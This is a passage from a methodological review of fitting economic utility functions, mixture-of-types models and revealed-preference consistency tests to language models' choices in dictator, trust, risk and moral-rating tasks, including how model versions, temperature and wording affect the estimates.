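A single chooser with Fehr and Schmidt's utility function can't produce two peaks in the distribution of gifts. Suppose that half of 100 gifts from £10 are £0 and the other half are £5. If β is below 1/2, the function makes £0 the most likely gift and £5 the least likely of those up to half. If β is above 1/2, it does the reverse. At exactly 1/2, utility is the same for every gift from £0 to £5, so each whole-pound gift in that range is equally likely. This is the best fit the function allows, yet it gives two thirds of the probability to gifts of £1 to £4, which never occurred. Its log-likelihood is −179, compared with −69 for a formula that assigns 50 per cent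 to each of the two actual gifts. The estimate of β = 1/2 would describe somebody who is indifferent between all gifts from £0 to £5, even though every actual gift was either £0 or £5.

The two peaks may come from different prompts. Ma gave each game a random persona, stake, temperature and relationship to the recipient, so a language model could answer each prompt consistently and still produce two peaks overall. Cook and colleagues pooled offers from three wordings, which could have the same effect. If the peaks do come from different prompts, separate estimates for each prompt would fit well.

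If both peaks appear in repeated answers to a single prompt, the usual remedy is a mixture of types. The researcher assumes several choosers with different parameters and estimates the share of each. For people who each make many choices, the likelihood is

L = Π_i Σ_c π_c Π_t P(choice t of person i, given θ_c),

where π_c is the share of type c and θ_c is its set of parameters. Each person keeps the same type through all their choices. Someone who gives generously in one decision should therefore do so in the others, and this is what allows the data to separate types from noise.

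Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (*The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, 2018; journal version 2019) applied this method to 174 Swiss students and found three types. Strong altruists, about 40 per cent of the students, would pay 86 cents to give another person a dollar when ahead and 19 cents when behind. Moderate altruists, about half, would pay 15 cents when ahead and 7 cents when behind. The remaining 10 per cent would pay to reduce the payoff of someone who was ahead of them. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, the first two types have guilt coefficients of about 0.46 and 0.13.

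The method assigned almost everybody clearly to one of three types, and these types were stable over time. Assignments were more ambiguous and the types unstable when it used two or four types instead. The researchers also used the three types to predict choices in trust games and in games of reward and punishment. Twelve parameters for the three types predicted the behaviour of 160 people almost as well as 640 parameters fitted to them individually. The one prediction that failed was that the type that disliked being behind would never repay trust, since people of this type did repay it when repayment was not too costly.

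A mixture is harder to interpret for a language model than for human subjects, because no single person links the answers to separate prompts. If each answer is a fresh draw, a researcher can fit almost any set of answers by adding types. Two types with β = 0.3 and β = 0.7 and very little noise reproduce the two peaks, but so do two with β = 0 and β = 0.9. The researcher can infer only that one coefficient is below 1/2 and the other is above it.

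Unlike the share of altruists in a human population, these shares would also depend on a setting the experimenter chooses, the temperature. For example, a single token might decide between an equal split and keeping everything, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent at temperature 1. At 0.5 the probabilities become 69 and 31 per cent, and near zero the model almost always chooses the equal split.

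Researchers could ask for several decisions in each conversation and treat the conversation as the unit of analysis. Suppose half of all dictator gifts are £0 and half are £5, and half of all trust-game receivers return nothing and half return £15. If two types exist, stingy answers should occur with other stingy answers, and generous with generous. If the language model draws each decision independently, all four combinations should be equally common. In Bauer and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 gave two replies in a single answer, and they were close to this second pattern. Even a strong link between decisions would not be enough to show that types exist, because the language model can read its earlier answer and may be staying consistent with it. Varying the order of the games across conversations would help to detect this.

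### New versions and related language models

A preference can be stable in one version of a language model and different in the next, since the new version has different weights. Such a change would not be evidence against the old version having had a coherent preference, but the published estimates would describe only the old version and would be hard to check. Schmidt and colleagues had also planned to collect answers at temperature 0, but a coding mistake left those answers out, and OpenAI had updated the model by the time they noticed. Buchanan and Foster selected language models with stable version names, yet the name they list for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ends in "latest", a label that a company can later attach to a newer model.

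A small amount of training can change a parameter a lot. Llama 3.1 8B started with a risk aversion of 9.1 on the scale of the earlier table, and Buchanan and Foster trained it towards two chosen levels, 0.1 and 4.5. On questions not used in training, they estimated 0.09 and 4.56. The longer training run took about two and a half hours. The result also supports their method, because the estimates match the levels they had chosen. It doesn't show how much an ordinary update changes preferences, since those updates have other aims.

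Ma tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, rather than successive versions, and found that they responded differently to the stake. As the stake rose from $10 to $100, the share that the smallest model gave changed in the same direction as it does in people. The largest model's share changed in the opposite direction, and the middle one's did not change significantly. Under Fehr and Schmidt's function, the best share does not depend on the stake.

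The two smaller Llama models gave more at higher temperatures, but the largest did not. For GPT-4o, Ma describes the effect as negative in the text but lists it as not significant in the summary table. Raising the temperature flattens the output probabilities, which can by itself raise or lower the average gift, so these results do not show that temperature changes a preference. The comparison between sizes is also uneven, because Ma kept only the games in which the model had worked out the payoffs correctly. These were 96 per cent of games for the middle-sized Llama but 40 per cent for the smallest.

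Changing the wording of a prompt can reverse a comparison between two models from the same family. In the table of risk aversion, Llama 3.1 8B is almost twice as risk-averse as Llama 3.1 70B under the main wording. Under the compact wording, the 8B model's coefficient is 0.2 and the 70B model's is 5.0. Anyone comparing an old version with a new one on a single prompt could therefore get the direction of the change wrong.

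Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, looked for a shared utility function across 39 language models. The models rated their agreement, from 0 to 5, with five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. The task did not involve sharing money. The models answered freely in the first round. In each of the next 160 rounds, they had to choose from a list of up to 100 combinations of answers, where agreeing more with one statement meant agreeing less with another. These lists work like budgets, so Seror could calculate a CCEI and compare it with the scores of 1,000 simulated choosers who picked at random from the same lists.

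Seven of the 39 language models beat at least 95 per cent of the random choosers. Luck alone would produce about two such results, and the probability of seven or more would be roughly 0.3 per cent if the 39 results were independent. Some language models therefore probably did have orderly preferences, but the lowest CCEI among those seven was only 0.333, and most of the 39 were not clearly distinguishable from random choice. The task may partly explain this, because several models chose "Option 1" throughout the constrained rounds, and a list of 100 combinations may not have included the one a consistent chooser would want.

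An experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from August 2024 beat 99 per cent of the random choosers, while the standard version beat 90 per cent but not 95. Each result comes from a single run of the survey, so the difference could be due to the change of version or to variation between runs.

Seror also fitted a utility function to each of the seven and found their ideal answers were mostly close to 2.5, the middle of the scale. This could reflect a shared moral outlook, but random answers would also tend to produce estimates near the middle. Llama 3.2 1B answered 0 to all five statements when it had a free choice, yet its fitted ideals were between 2.2 and 2.8.

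To compare the seven language models without assuming a particular formula, Seror repeatedly drew about 20 answers from each and sorted the models into groups whose combined answers could come from one utility function. The standard was lenient, allowing a CCEI as low as 0.333. Each pair of models shared a group in 24 to 48 per cent of 500 trials, with an average of 30 per cent. Seror interprets this as a common core with variation around it. The average would be easier to interpret if resampling showed how often two separate runs of one model land in the same group. A rate of 90 per cent would indicate real differences between the seven, while a rate of 35 per cent would mean that most of the apparent variety is noise.
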